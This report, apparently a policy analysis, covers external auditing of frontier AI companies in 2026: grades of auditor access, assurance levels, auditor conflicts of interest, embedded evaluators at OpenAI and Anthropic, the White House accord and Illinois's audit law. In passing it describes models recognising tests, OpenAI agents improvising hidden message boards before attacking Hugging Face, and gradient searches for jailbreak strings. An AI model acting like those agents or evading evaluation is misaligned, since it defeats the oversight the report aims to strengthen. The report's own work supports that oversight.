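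OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four outside groups do not cover governance. None of the tasks described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concerns what OpenAI's board is told or who can overrule a safety objection. California sued the company the week the agreements became public. The state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control and an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI has no published governance audit that could support or weaken that claim. If the case proceeds, the state's lawyers may obtain many of the emails and minutes that a governance auditor would have requested.

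## What the auditor may see, and how much assurance follows

An external auditor usually sees only what the company has agreed to show, unlike a court, which can order the company to hand over emails and minutes. What the company agrees to show limits which of the five types of audit are possible and how much confidence their conclusions deserve.

### Grades of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) borrows terms from software testing to describe auditors' access. An auditor with black-box access can send inputs to a system and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as activations or the model's probability for each possible next token. White-box access is unrestricted, so the auditor can study the weights and fine-tune the model. The paper adds a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, for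 code, training data, documents and the results of the developer's own tests.

In practice companies grant mixtures of these. The table arranges the common ones and matches them to the types of audit they support:

| Access | What the auditor can do with it | Types of audit it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Test the product that customers use and look for jailbreaks | Basic system evaluations; outside tests of the filters in deployment and security audits |
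| Queries with safeguards off and reasoning visible | Measure abilities that refusals would hide; read the model's stated reasons; compare results with filters on and off | Stronger evaluations of capabilities and propensities; tests of safeguards in deployment audits |
| Partial internals and logs | Look for signs that the model recognises a test; see what it did when employees used it | Some evaluations of internal workings; audits of internal deployment; investigations of incidents |
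| Full weights and training records | Fine-tune freely, use any interpretability method and trace a tendency to the data behind it | The most thorough system evaluations; reviews of finished training runs |
| Documents and interviews | Find out what the company plans, who decides and what its own tests found | Audits of training plans, deployment plans, security and governance |

The last row describes a separate kind of access that an auditor may need alongside any of the others. An auditor with a model's weights but no documents cannot review the developer's methods. A governance auditor may never need to query a model, and an auditor of a planned training run has no model to query.

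Writers use the labels "black-box" and "grey-box" inconsistently. Casper and colleagues count token probabilities as grey-box information, while Brundage and colleagues include them in a package they call black-box. So it is safer for an audit report to list exactly what the auditor received.

### What queries miss

Casper and colleagues argue that querying a model is not enough for a rigorous audit. When they wrote their paper, outside audits of the leading proprietary models had relied mainly on queries, as far as the public knew. An auditor who gets a refusal to a dangerous request cannot tell whether it came from the model or from a separate filter. The difference matters because someone who steals the model can run it without the filter. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them and leave the underlying flaw in place.

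Queries are also an inefficient way to search for rare failures. Suppose an auditor wants to find a 20-token string that makes a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens stop refusing harmful requests. There are two million ways to change one token in any starting string, and an auditor limited to queries would have to try them one by one. An auditor with the weights can calculate a gradient, which estimates the effect of all these changes at once, and then test only the few hundred most promising. If this stronger attack fails, that is better evidence that the model is robust than a failed search by queries.

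*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least queries, because they provide concrete evidence about the particular system being audited. Auditors can repeat them easily and use them on any kind of model, with less risk of leaking secrets. The paper leaves open when auditors need more than queries, so it disagrees with Casper and colleagues less than it might seem to. Its claim that query results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice looks too strong now that models such as GPT-6 Astra often recognise when they are being tested.

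Companies and auditors both have interests in this debate. Casper and colleagues point out that when Google lobbied over the European Union's AI Act in 2021, it claimed without support that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code. Several of Casper's co-authors worked at Apollo Research, which sells evaluations and benefits if companies must give evaluators more access.

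It is hard to measure how much extra access helps, because in an ordinary audit nobody knows which flaws the auditors missed. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a flaw and seeing which teams find it. The experiment mentioned earlier, in which auditors uncovered a planted objective, shows that auditors can find planted flaws. It is weaker evidence that they can find accidental ones, which may leave different traces. Comparing levels of access also requires many teams at each level, because with only a few, differences in skill could be mistaken for effects of access.

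### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how far they can rely on an audit. The levels describe confidence in the conclusion, whatever it is, so an auditor could report with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Error or deception? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with reasoning visible and safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Private tests of dangerous capabilities, some attacks on safeguards, interviews with key staff | Can find glaring errors; cannot detect intentional concealment |
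| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial internals, sample logs, some training data, computing records, safety cases, staff from several departments | Repeating some of the company's own evaluations; checking that the tested model is the one in use | Can find negligence and selective reporting in the areas examined; cannot rule out sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data, relevant staff and internal communications | Automated monitoring; reviewing major decisions as the company makes them | Can find most concealment; could miss collusion or compromised monitoring |
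| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections of facilities | Several independent teams, physical tests of hardware, rewards for whistleblowers | Can rule out significant deception, except by completely new techniques |

An auditor needs much more access to rule out deception than to find mistakes. If a company's errors are scattered through its records, a random sample will probably contain some of them. But a company trying to deceive the auditor can leave damaging records off the list the auditor samples from, and then even a larger sample won't find them. The auditor needs an independent way to check that the list is complete.

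Auditors could try to account for all the company's computing. Suppose a company has 100,000 AI chips, which can supply 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If known training, customer use, repairs and idle time add up to 70 million, the remaining two million equal about 2,800 chips running all month, possibly on a training run the company didn't disclose. The company might also have lied about how many chips it owns, so auditors at AAL-4 would inspect sites and verify the hardware.

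Brundage and colleagues compare AAL-4 to the verification of arms control treaties and think an agreement between the United States and China may eventually require it. Someone who believes that a company would take any opportunity to cheat still shouldn't rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes are very high.

In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting secrets and standardising their methods. They guessed that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment, and called both dates uncertain. They thought all frontier AI should get at least an AAL-1 audit, and that the leading companies should aim for AAL-2 soon.

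### Progress during 2026

Auditors gained considerably more access during 2026, although nobody seems to have published a rating of the new arrangements on this scale. METR's early 2026 review of internal AI use at four companies was broader than a typical AAL-1 audit of one system, but the assessment window was only a month. METR says the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

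In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff can share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. This access is close to AAL-2 and goes beyond it in some respects, but an auditor at AAL-3 would have authority to examine anything, including the architecture.

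Anthropic's other evaluators see less than METR does. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report. Readers who hear only that Anthropic has "outside evaluators" may assume they all have METR's access.

Access also varies under OpenAI's November agreements. The company says its four assessors can get model checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. By comparison, AAL-3 auditors would have continuous access to internal communications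 about safety.

If an OpenAI employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo Research, one of the four, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the two can have a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, but an employee with a serious complaint may not want the company to know about the conversation. The month before, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

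Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, also limit how it can use what it hears. It cannot publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may say publicly that OpenAI declined to attest. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but Apollo may learn something important in an interview and be unable to report it. The interview is still useful if Apollo learns from it which logs to request.

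Readers can judge how much assurance an audit gives only if the auditors disclose their access. *Audit Cards* (2025), which surveyed 28 earlier works on AI evaluations, proposes a standard summary covering who the auditors were, what they examined and how, what resources they had, the integrity of the process and who reviewed the work. SecureBio already states which versions of a model it tested, for how long, and how any limits on its access affected its judgement. METR disclosed that it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published post.

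### Judging a company by one product

An audit can be right about a product and still mislead people about the company that makes it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, a wrong conclusion that comes from judging the whole by only one part.

The simplest way for an audit to miss a dangerous system is for the auditor to examine only the most visible or best-behaved one. A developer may also have research models, early versions for partners, and internal tools with wider permissions than anything it sells. Suppose it runs 20 versions and one of them is dangerous. An auditor who picks five at random has a 25% chance of including the dangerous one, but cannot calculate the chance if the company picks the five.

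Parts that are each safe can also combine into an unsafe system. A model might refuse to plan an attack in a single conversation but help with each step when the user splits the plan between several conversations. Conversely, strong controls may keep the risk low even if the model by itself has worrying abilities. A company might also protect its public product well but leave its training systems exposed, so that an audit of the product misses the easiest way to steal the model. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier developers have had AI research secrets stolen. Abstraction errors can also come from configuration drift, in which the system changes after the test.

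They therefore want the lead auditor to look at the whole organisation, including its models and surrounding software, its computing hardware and its governance. Hardware matters partly because a company could be training or using a model the auditor doesn't know about. Understanding governance helps the auditor decide how far to trust other evidence. For example, a test report deserves more scrutiny if its writer would have lost a bonus by delaying the launch.

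Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught what led to the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company-wide audit would have covered that period, although it could still have missed the problem.

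A small team conducting a broad audit may examine everything superficially. Brundage and colleagues would have the lead auditor bring in specialists, and they accept narrower audits if the report explains how the part examined relates to the whole company. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) takes a more focused approach, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims. This produces clearer conclusions, but evaluators could overlook a danger that the developer has made no claim about.

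The November agreements could be misunderstood in the same way. METR's first alignment assessment at OpenAI covers a single reinforcement learning run, so even if METR finds nothing wrong, readers will learn little about the company's other models or how it would handle a warning.

### Protecting secrets

Developers worry that auditors will leak information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some details of its safety work could help malicious people, while others, such as computing and training information, are commercially sensitive. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Companies and evaluators therefore disagree about redactions even when both act in good faith.

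Casper and colleagues describe a technical compromise they call "de facto white-box" access. The auditor writes a program, and the developer runs it on its own computers and returns only the results. The auditor can calculate gradients, read activations and fine-tune the model without being able to copy its weights. If a model took up two terabytes and the developer capped the results at one gigabyte a day, smuggling out the whole model would take about five and a half years.

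This arrangement protects the model's weights much better than its design. Someone who can run any calculation on a model's internal layers will learn a good deal about how its developer built it. A company that refuses to reveal its architecture may therefore have to refuse some interpretability work, and auditors should disclose any such refusal in their report.

Physical and contractual restrictions are the main ways to protect secrets that people can memorise. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Apollo Research follows "least privilege", which means that as few people as practical see sensitive information. An AI system could also summarise documents that the company will not show to any outsider, but the summary would be only as trustworthy as the system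 that wrote it. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes when reading the Hugging Face records.

Contracts can limit what a company may remove from a report. Anthropic can require METR to redact information only if it falls into narrow categories that Anthropic and METR defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. Under its terms with Apollo, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request one simply because a finding is unfavourable. In both cases, readers learn that something has been removed.

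Audits also require money and staff time. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit at least $1 million, and audits at the two highest levels several million dollars a year. These sums are small compared with the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4. The demand on staff time may be the larger burden, because only a few engineers can explain a particular training run and they are usually busy with the next one. Keeping records in a standard form would save them from answering the same questions for every auditor.

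### When one report is not enough

A report on a company's board structure or building security can stay accurate for months, but models and filters change faster. Frontier developers make a major release about every 110 days, according to the estimate cited earlier, so an auditor who started on the day of one release and took 90 days would publish only about 20 days before the next.

Continuous monitoring should replace one-off reports when the system is likely to change before the auditor finishes, or when serious harm could happen between visits. Both conditions apply to advanced models that work inside a company with access to its code and computers. OpenAI's agents improvised message boards for about two months before they attacked Hugging Face, so an annual review could easily have missed the whole episode.

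Continuous monitoring is also necessary when the company might behave differently while auditors are present. A developer could hide a training run by waiting until an inspection ended, but hiding it would be much harder if an outsider received computing records every day.

The automated monitoring that Brundage and colleagues propose could compare the audited model with the public one statistically. Suppose the audited model gives a certain answer to a test question 60% of the time and the public model gives it 50% of the time. With 1,000 samples from each, the difference would be about four and a half times its standard error, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance. The auditor would know that something had changed but would still have to find out what, and whether it was dangerous.

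Monitoring what a model does inside the company produces far more data than people can read. If employees gave the model a million tasks a day and the monitor wrongly flagged one in 1,000, the auditors would get 1,000 false alarms a day. A team of six could investigate only a sample and would have to rely on the company's own staff or another AI system for the rest.

It is also hard to monitor a company continuously without working inside it. According to Infobae, Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently at the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's kind of access, but bank examiners answer to a regulator, whereas METR is there because Anthropic chose to let it in.

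## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Nearly all the external audits described so far took place because a developer agreed to them. The developer usually chose the auditor and helped set the scope, and it could decline to invite the auditor back. An auditor in that position has a reason to please the company it is examining. This conflict of interest can undermine an audit even if the auditor has excellent access.

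### How the conflict arises

Only a handful of companies build frontier AI systems, so auditors of these systems have few possible clients. An AI auditor with four clients that pay equal fees loses a quarter of its income when one leaves, compared with 0.1% for an accounting firm with 1,000 such clients.

The client also chooses the auditor, which can bias the result even if nobody is dishonest. Suppose five honest auditors each have an independent 20% chance of accepting a weak safety case. If the company can consult all five before hiring one, there is a 67% chance that at least one will accept it. The public then sees only the favourable report.

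An auditor that wants more work from a client gains financially by softening a harsh report if the expected loss of business from a harsh report is greater than the expected loss from being caught softening it. For example, if the client's future business is worth $5 million (five years at $1 million a year) and a harsh report raises the chance of losing it by 30 percentage points, the harsh report costs the auditor $1.5 million on average. If a softened report has a 2% chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost the auditor $20 million, softening the report costs only $400,000 on average.

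These numbers are invented, but q is probably low in frontier AI because most of the evidence is confidential. Few auditors would do this sum deliberately. They are more likely to keep giving a valued client the benefit of the doubt without noticing.

An unpaid evaluator still depends on the company for access, which the company can withdraw. METR took no payment for investigating the Hugging Face attack, but concern about future invitations still influenced some of its wording and redactions. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that auditors need independence "financially and otherwise", because an auditor that publishes an unfavourable report may wonder whether it will lose business.

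The standard warning from accounting is Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other services, so a dispute over the accounts would have put both fees at risk. Andersen also had a reputation and many other clients to lose, and the scandal destroyed the firm. That risk had not made it strict enough, perhaps because discovery seemed unlikely.

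### The Gujarat trial

The best experimental evidence on changing these incentives comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat required many factories to choose and pay a private firm for a yearly environmental audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year trial with the state's environmental regulator, covering 473 factories, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

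About half the factories, chosen at random, each got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy. The remaining factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

Under the old rules, the regulator learned very little from the audits. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but independent measurements found that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and were more truthful under the new ones, so a lack of skill cannot explain the false reports. Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations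 on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

The trial is strong evidence that auditors respond to who hires and pays them, and there is no obvious reason AI auditors would be different. But it changed assignment, payment and re-checking together, so it cannot show which change had the largest effect. A central fund for AI audits might achieve much less if nobody re-checked the results.

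Re-checking an AI audit would also be harder. Gujarat's auditors compared a measurement with a legal limit, and another technician could repeat the measurement. Some questions about AI are similar, such as whether a filter stops a known jailbreak or whether a company ran a test it had promised. Many others depend on judgement. For example, METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted cheating. An auditor who wanted to please a client could pick the rule that suited the client best and defend it in good faith. A second auditor could object to the choice but could not show that the report was false. Requiring auditors to choose such rules before seeing any results would help.

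Random assignment suits a state with hundreds of factories and many interchangeable auditors. In frontier AI, a lottery among all auditors might send a specialist in biological weapons to examine a company's network security. A regulator could still choose at random from the few teams qualified for each job. The factories also had a regulator that could punish them for a bad report, which may be why the worst polluters improved most.

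### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for an outside organisation, ideally with access similar to an employee's. This improves access but can worsen the conflict of interest, because the evaluator shares an office with the people whose work they judge and can stay only as long as the company allows.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly promised to do the same and spoke of "employee-like access". Later that month OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of the principles gives the company time to fix findings before the assessor publishes them. This delay is sensible when the finding is a security flaw that attackers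 could exploit, but it mainly benefits the company when the finding is that managers ignored a warning.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluators came from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. CNBC reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent, although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. METR and other non-profit evaluators planned to use their own funds. The six METR employees who started in October therefore rely on Anthropic for all the information they see, but not for their salaries.

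There is some evidence that an evaluator in this position can publish an unwelcome finding. One example is METR's November finding that AI might be doubling Anthropic's pace. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted that acceleration with Amodei's own calls to slow down. But METR's report is heavily redacted, so the public cannot tell how much worse or better the full version looks.

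OpenAI named its four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* show how much control a company can keep over an assessor it does not pay. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, agreed to spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It may also screen the team for conflicts of interest, and so helps judge whether its own assessors are independent.

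Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can redact non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results, however alarming, about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It has access to at least one such model. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes directly to that committee. It also plans to publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

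Apollo can propose employees to interview, but OpenAI selects them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it makes OpenAI look bad. Apollo would struggle to check this, since a document can contain both a trade secret and evidence of a mistake. Apollo's main protection is its right to explain publicly how it did its work and what limited it, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency".

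METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is assessing, but Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that the assessment is less extensive than METR had proposed. Goodfire is the least independent of the four, because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The possibility of another offer gives Goodfire a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

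Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily and he considers the partners credible, but he says they fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, which will be an early test of whether the relationships deepen.

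### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators rely on employees to point them to problems, so an employee's fear of talking to them can hinder an audit as much as a missing document. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC, Korbak and Balesni believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators.

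Korbak had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI during the Hugging Face investigation, in which Balesni also took part. Korbak, Wang and Balesni sent an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to three of OpenAI's oversight and advisory bodies. They wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time, which encouraged staff to draw on independent safety organisations, and they denied being the source of a leak to the press. They argued that if conduct that was normal one month could get someone dismissed the next, nobody at the company would know what was allowed.

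*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. The company said it was still committed to external assessors. It had a legitimate interest in the matter, because an employee who shares model designs without permission can do serious harm even with good motives.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing the messages and the rules that applied when the researchers sent them. The two accounts are partly compatible, since someone can break an information policy while talking to an evaluator. The November agreements count against the idea that OpenAI wanted to end its work with METR or Apollo. But they also gave the company closer control over conversations with staff, which the researchers had warned about. Nolan (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward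 questions* that AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

The dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to assessors, whichever account is right. A company could reduce that effect by writing down what staff may tell an assessor and letting them speak in private within those limits. It would need to do this before an investigation begins, so that staff don't have to guess what they may say.

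### Money and people

The evaluators are much smaller than the companies they examine. CNBC reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the leading developers employ thousands. If METR placed six people at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord, it would need 36, leaving fewer than 14 for its other research.

Funding for organizations that test AI models is growing quickly. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during the year and announced $40 million in new funding.

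Donations let METR refuse payment from developers, which a firm that depends on audit fees could not do for long. But METR still depends on its donors, who can lose interest or favour some risks over others, and a donor with shares in an AI company has a conflict of interest. METR also relied on free use of OpenAI's models for the Hugging Face work. An evaluator could hardly have read the records without the help of AI models, but a public fund could also pay for their use.

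More money will not produce experienced evaluators quickly. Developers want to hire the people who understand frontier training, and those people move between developers and evaluators. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research before he joined OpenAI, and Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute. Such moves spread knowledge, but an evaluator who hopes for a job at a company may hesitate to embarrass it.

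### Ways to reduce the conflict

The proposed remedies deal with different parts of the problem:

| Remedy | What it changes | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator assigns the auditor | The company cannot shop for a lenient auditor or drop a strict one | There may be too few qualified auditors, and the company may still limit access |
| Companies pay into a common pool | No auditor's fee depends on pleasing the company it examines | Companies keep their influence if they run the pool or can leave it |
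| Cooling-off periods between jobs | Auditors have less reason to please a future employer, and do not review their own recent work | Fewer experts are available |
| Accreditation | Unqualified firms cannot sell audits, and accredited ones have something to lose | Accreditors need standards to apply, and may favour established firms |
| An overseer re-checks audits | A softened report is more likely to come to light | The overseer needs access to the same secrets |

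In the terms used earlier, assignment reduces d, because a harsh report no longer affects whether the auditor gets more work from that company. Re-checking raises q, and the threat of losing accreditation raises L. Pooling payments does little by itself if the company still chooses which auditor is paid. The best evidence is for combining assignment, pooled payment and re-checking, as the Gujarat trial did.

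Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial relationships and use standard terms that make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. They would require cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditors and AI companies, in either direction, and they call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that the United States created after Enron to oversee accounting firms. It would be a non-profit that could revoke auditors' accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards.

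OpenAI has adopted part of this list. The protocols in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Rules a company writes for its own assessors are weaker than rules from outside, because the company can change them before the next audit.

Accreditation is spreading, and California is creating a register of AI auditors, but accreditors still have few agreed standards to work from. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the White House accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment under the accord with audits of very different quality. She also warns against letting a firm assess safety controls that it helped to design. Andersen had a similar conflict of interest when it audited Enron while doing other work for the company. Desai runs a firm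 that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule requiring it, but she is right that the accord leaves these terms undefined.

### Public or private auditors

Governments could avoid some of these conflicts by doing the audits themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues) compared nine auditing regimes from other high-risk industries, including those for aircraft certification, nuclear cybersecurity and company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where failures could badly hurt outsiders, the information was sensitive and claims were expensive to verify. According to the paper, auditors chosen by the company they audit have a reason to be lenient so that it will choose them again, whereas auditors appointed by a public authority have a reason to do good work.

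Stein and colleagues think advanced AI has many of the features that favour public auditors. They want public bodies directly involved in safety-critical evaluations, especially those that require access to a model's internals. Under public oversight, private firms could handle governance audits, security audits and tests that only query the model. A large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of public employees for this, several times METR's staff.

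The nine cases show how governments divide the work, but Stein and colleagues did not measure which arrangements prevent the most harm. Public auditors also have weaknesses that the comparison of incentives can hide. The UK AI Security Institute could not properly test the final safeguards on GPT-5.5, so a government evaluator without a legal right of access may depend on a company's goodwill, much as METR does. A government may also want its AI industry to grow. CNBC reports that President Trump praised the companies' "self-policing" and was unwilling to impede the industry. An auditor reporting to such a government might feel pressure to be lenient even if no company paid it.

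Brundage and colleagues prefer a mix of for-profit and non-profit auditors because they doubt that governments alone would have enough expertise, staff and flexibility to keep up with AI. Several of these colleagues work for evaluators that would benefit, including METR, Apollo and Transluce. Andrew Freedman, whose policy non-profit Fathom promotes government-licensed private auditors, told CNBC that without government oversight, private auditors could start "rubber-stamping" to keep their clients.

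Both proposals include private auditors with a public check on them. They differ mainly over who should examine the most sensitive parts of a model. Stein and colleagues also separate the tasks of developing an audit's method, collecting the evidence and judging it, each of which a different organisation can do. In American nuclear cybersecurity, for example, the companies' own staff help collect the evidence, but public bodies judge it. For a frontier model, a private team could run the tests and give the raw results to a public institute to interpret. The institute would need fewer testers of its own, and the developer would not choose who made the final judgement.

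## How findings are made to count: law, agreements and liability

Even when an auditor has full access and no conflict of interest, its report prevents harm only if somebody acts on it, for example by repairing a filter, delaying a release or cancelling a training run. Sharkey and colleagues therefore want an enforceable plan for acting on alarming results. The people who can take these steps usually work for the company and have commercial reasons to continue as planned.

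Sometimes a company acts on an auditor's findings without being forced to, as OpenAI did when it fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. If the auditor publishes the report, customers, employees and politicians can press a reluctant company to act. A regulator with the right powers can fine the company or forbid a release. A court can treat an ignored warning as evidence of carelessness, and an insurer that reads the report can raise the premium or refuse cover.

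Law, agreements and liability differ greatly in how strongly they push a company to act on an auditor's findings. Suppose an auditor recommends delaying a product by 60 days, and the product would earn $2 million a day, so the delay would cost $120 million. A company that cared only about money would wait if it expected to lose more than that by ignoring the auditor. A guaranteed fine of $3 million would not be enough to make it wait, but a 10% chance of a $2 billion court judgment would, because the expected loss is $200 million.

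### The White House accord

The American federal government has mostly relied on companies to act voluntarily. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the president ordered a voluntary system in June 2026 for officials to examine frontier models before their public release. On 29 September he signed the one-page White House accord with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised four layers of control:

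1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and hacking that nobody intended.
2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes what they identify.

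In the third layer, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". A weak control can meet that standard. If a company means its monitor to check 10% of coding tasks and it does, the auditor could give a clean report even though nobody checks the other 90%.

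The accord leaves the board committee to decide how to respond to an auditor's findings. The National Law Review points out that the accord does not prescribe what directors must do when an auditor identifies a serious problem, and does not require anyone to publish the audit reports. A committee that accepted a slow or partial repair would be hard to fault, and outsiders might never hear of it. The accord, which President Trump called "morally binding", also sets no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance.

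CNA lists the dates that the White House announced on 3 December. Besides the deadlines already mentioned for the external auditor (31 December 2026) and the minimum internal standards (31 January 2027), the companies agreed to form the internal team by the end of December and to announce by then how they will put their internal controls in place. They "will aim to" have the board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance with the accord. A committee that met on time could have very little to review, because the standards would only just have taken effect.

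The accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. On 4 October the president announced an interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by around 1 February.

### What the laws require

Of the three American states with comprehensive frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires an independent audit, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies this requirement to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It concerns catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as risks of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people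 or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

Each of these companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. From 1 January 2028, it must also hire an auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the Act's requirements on frameworks and disclosure. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the company may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. The auditor reports whether the company substantially complied, explains any material deviations, recommends improvements, and assesses the internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry them out. Within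 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency.

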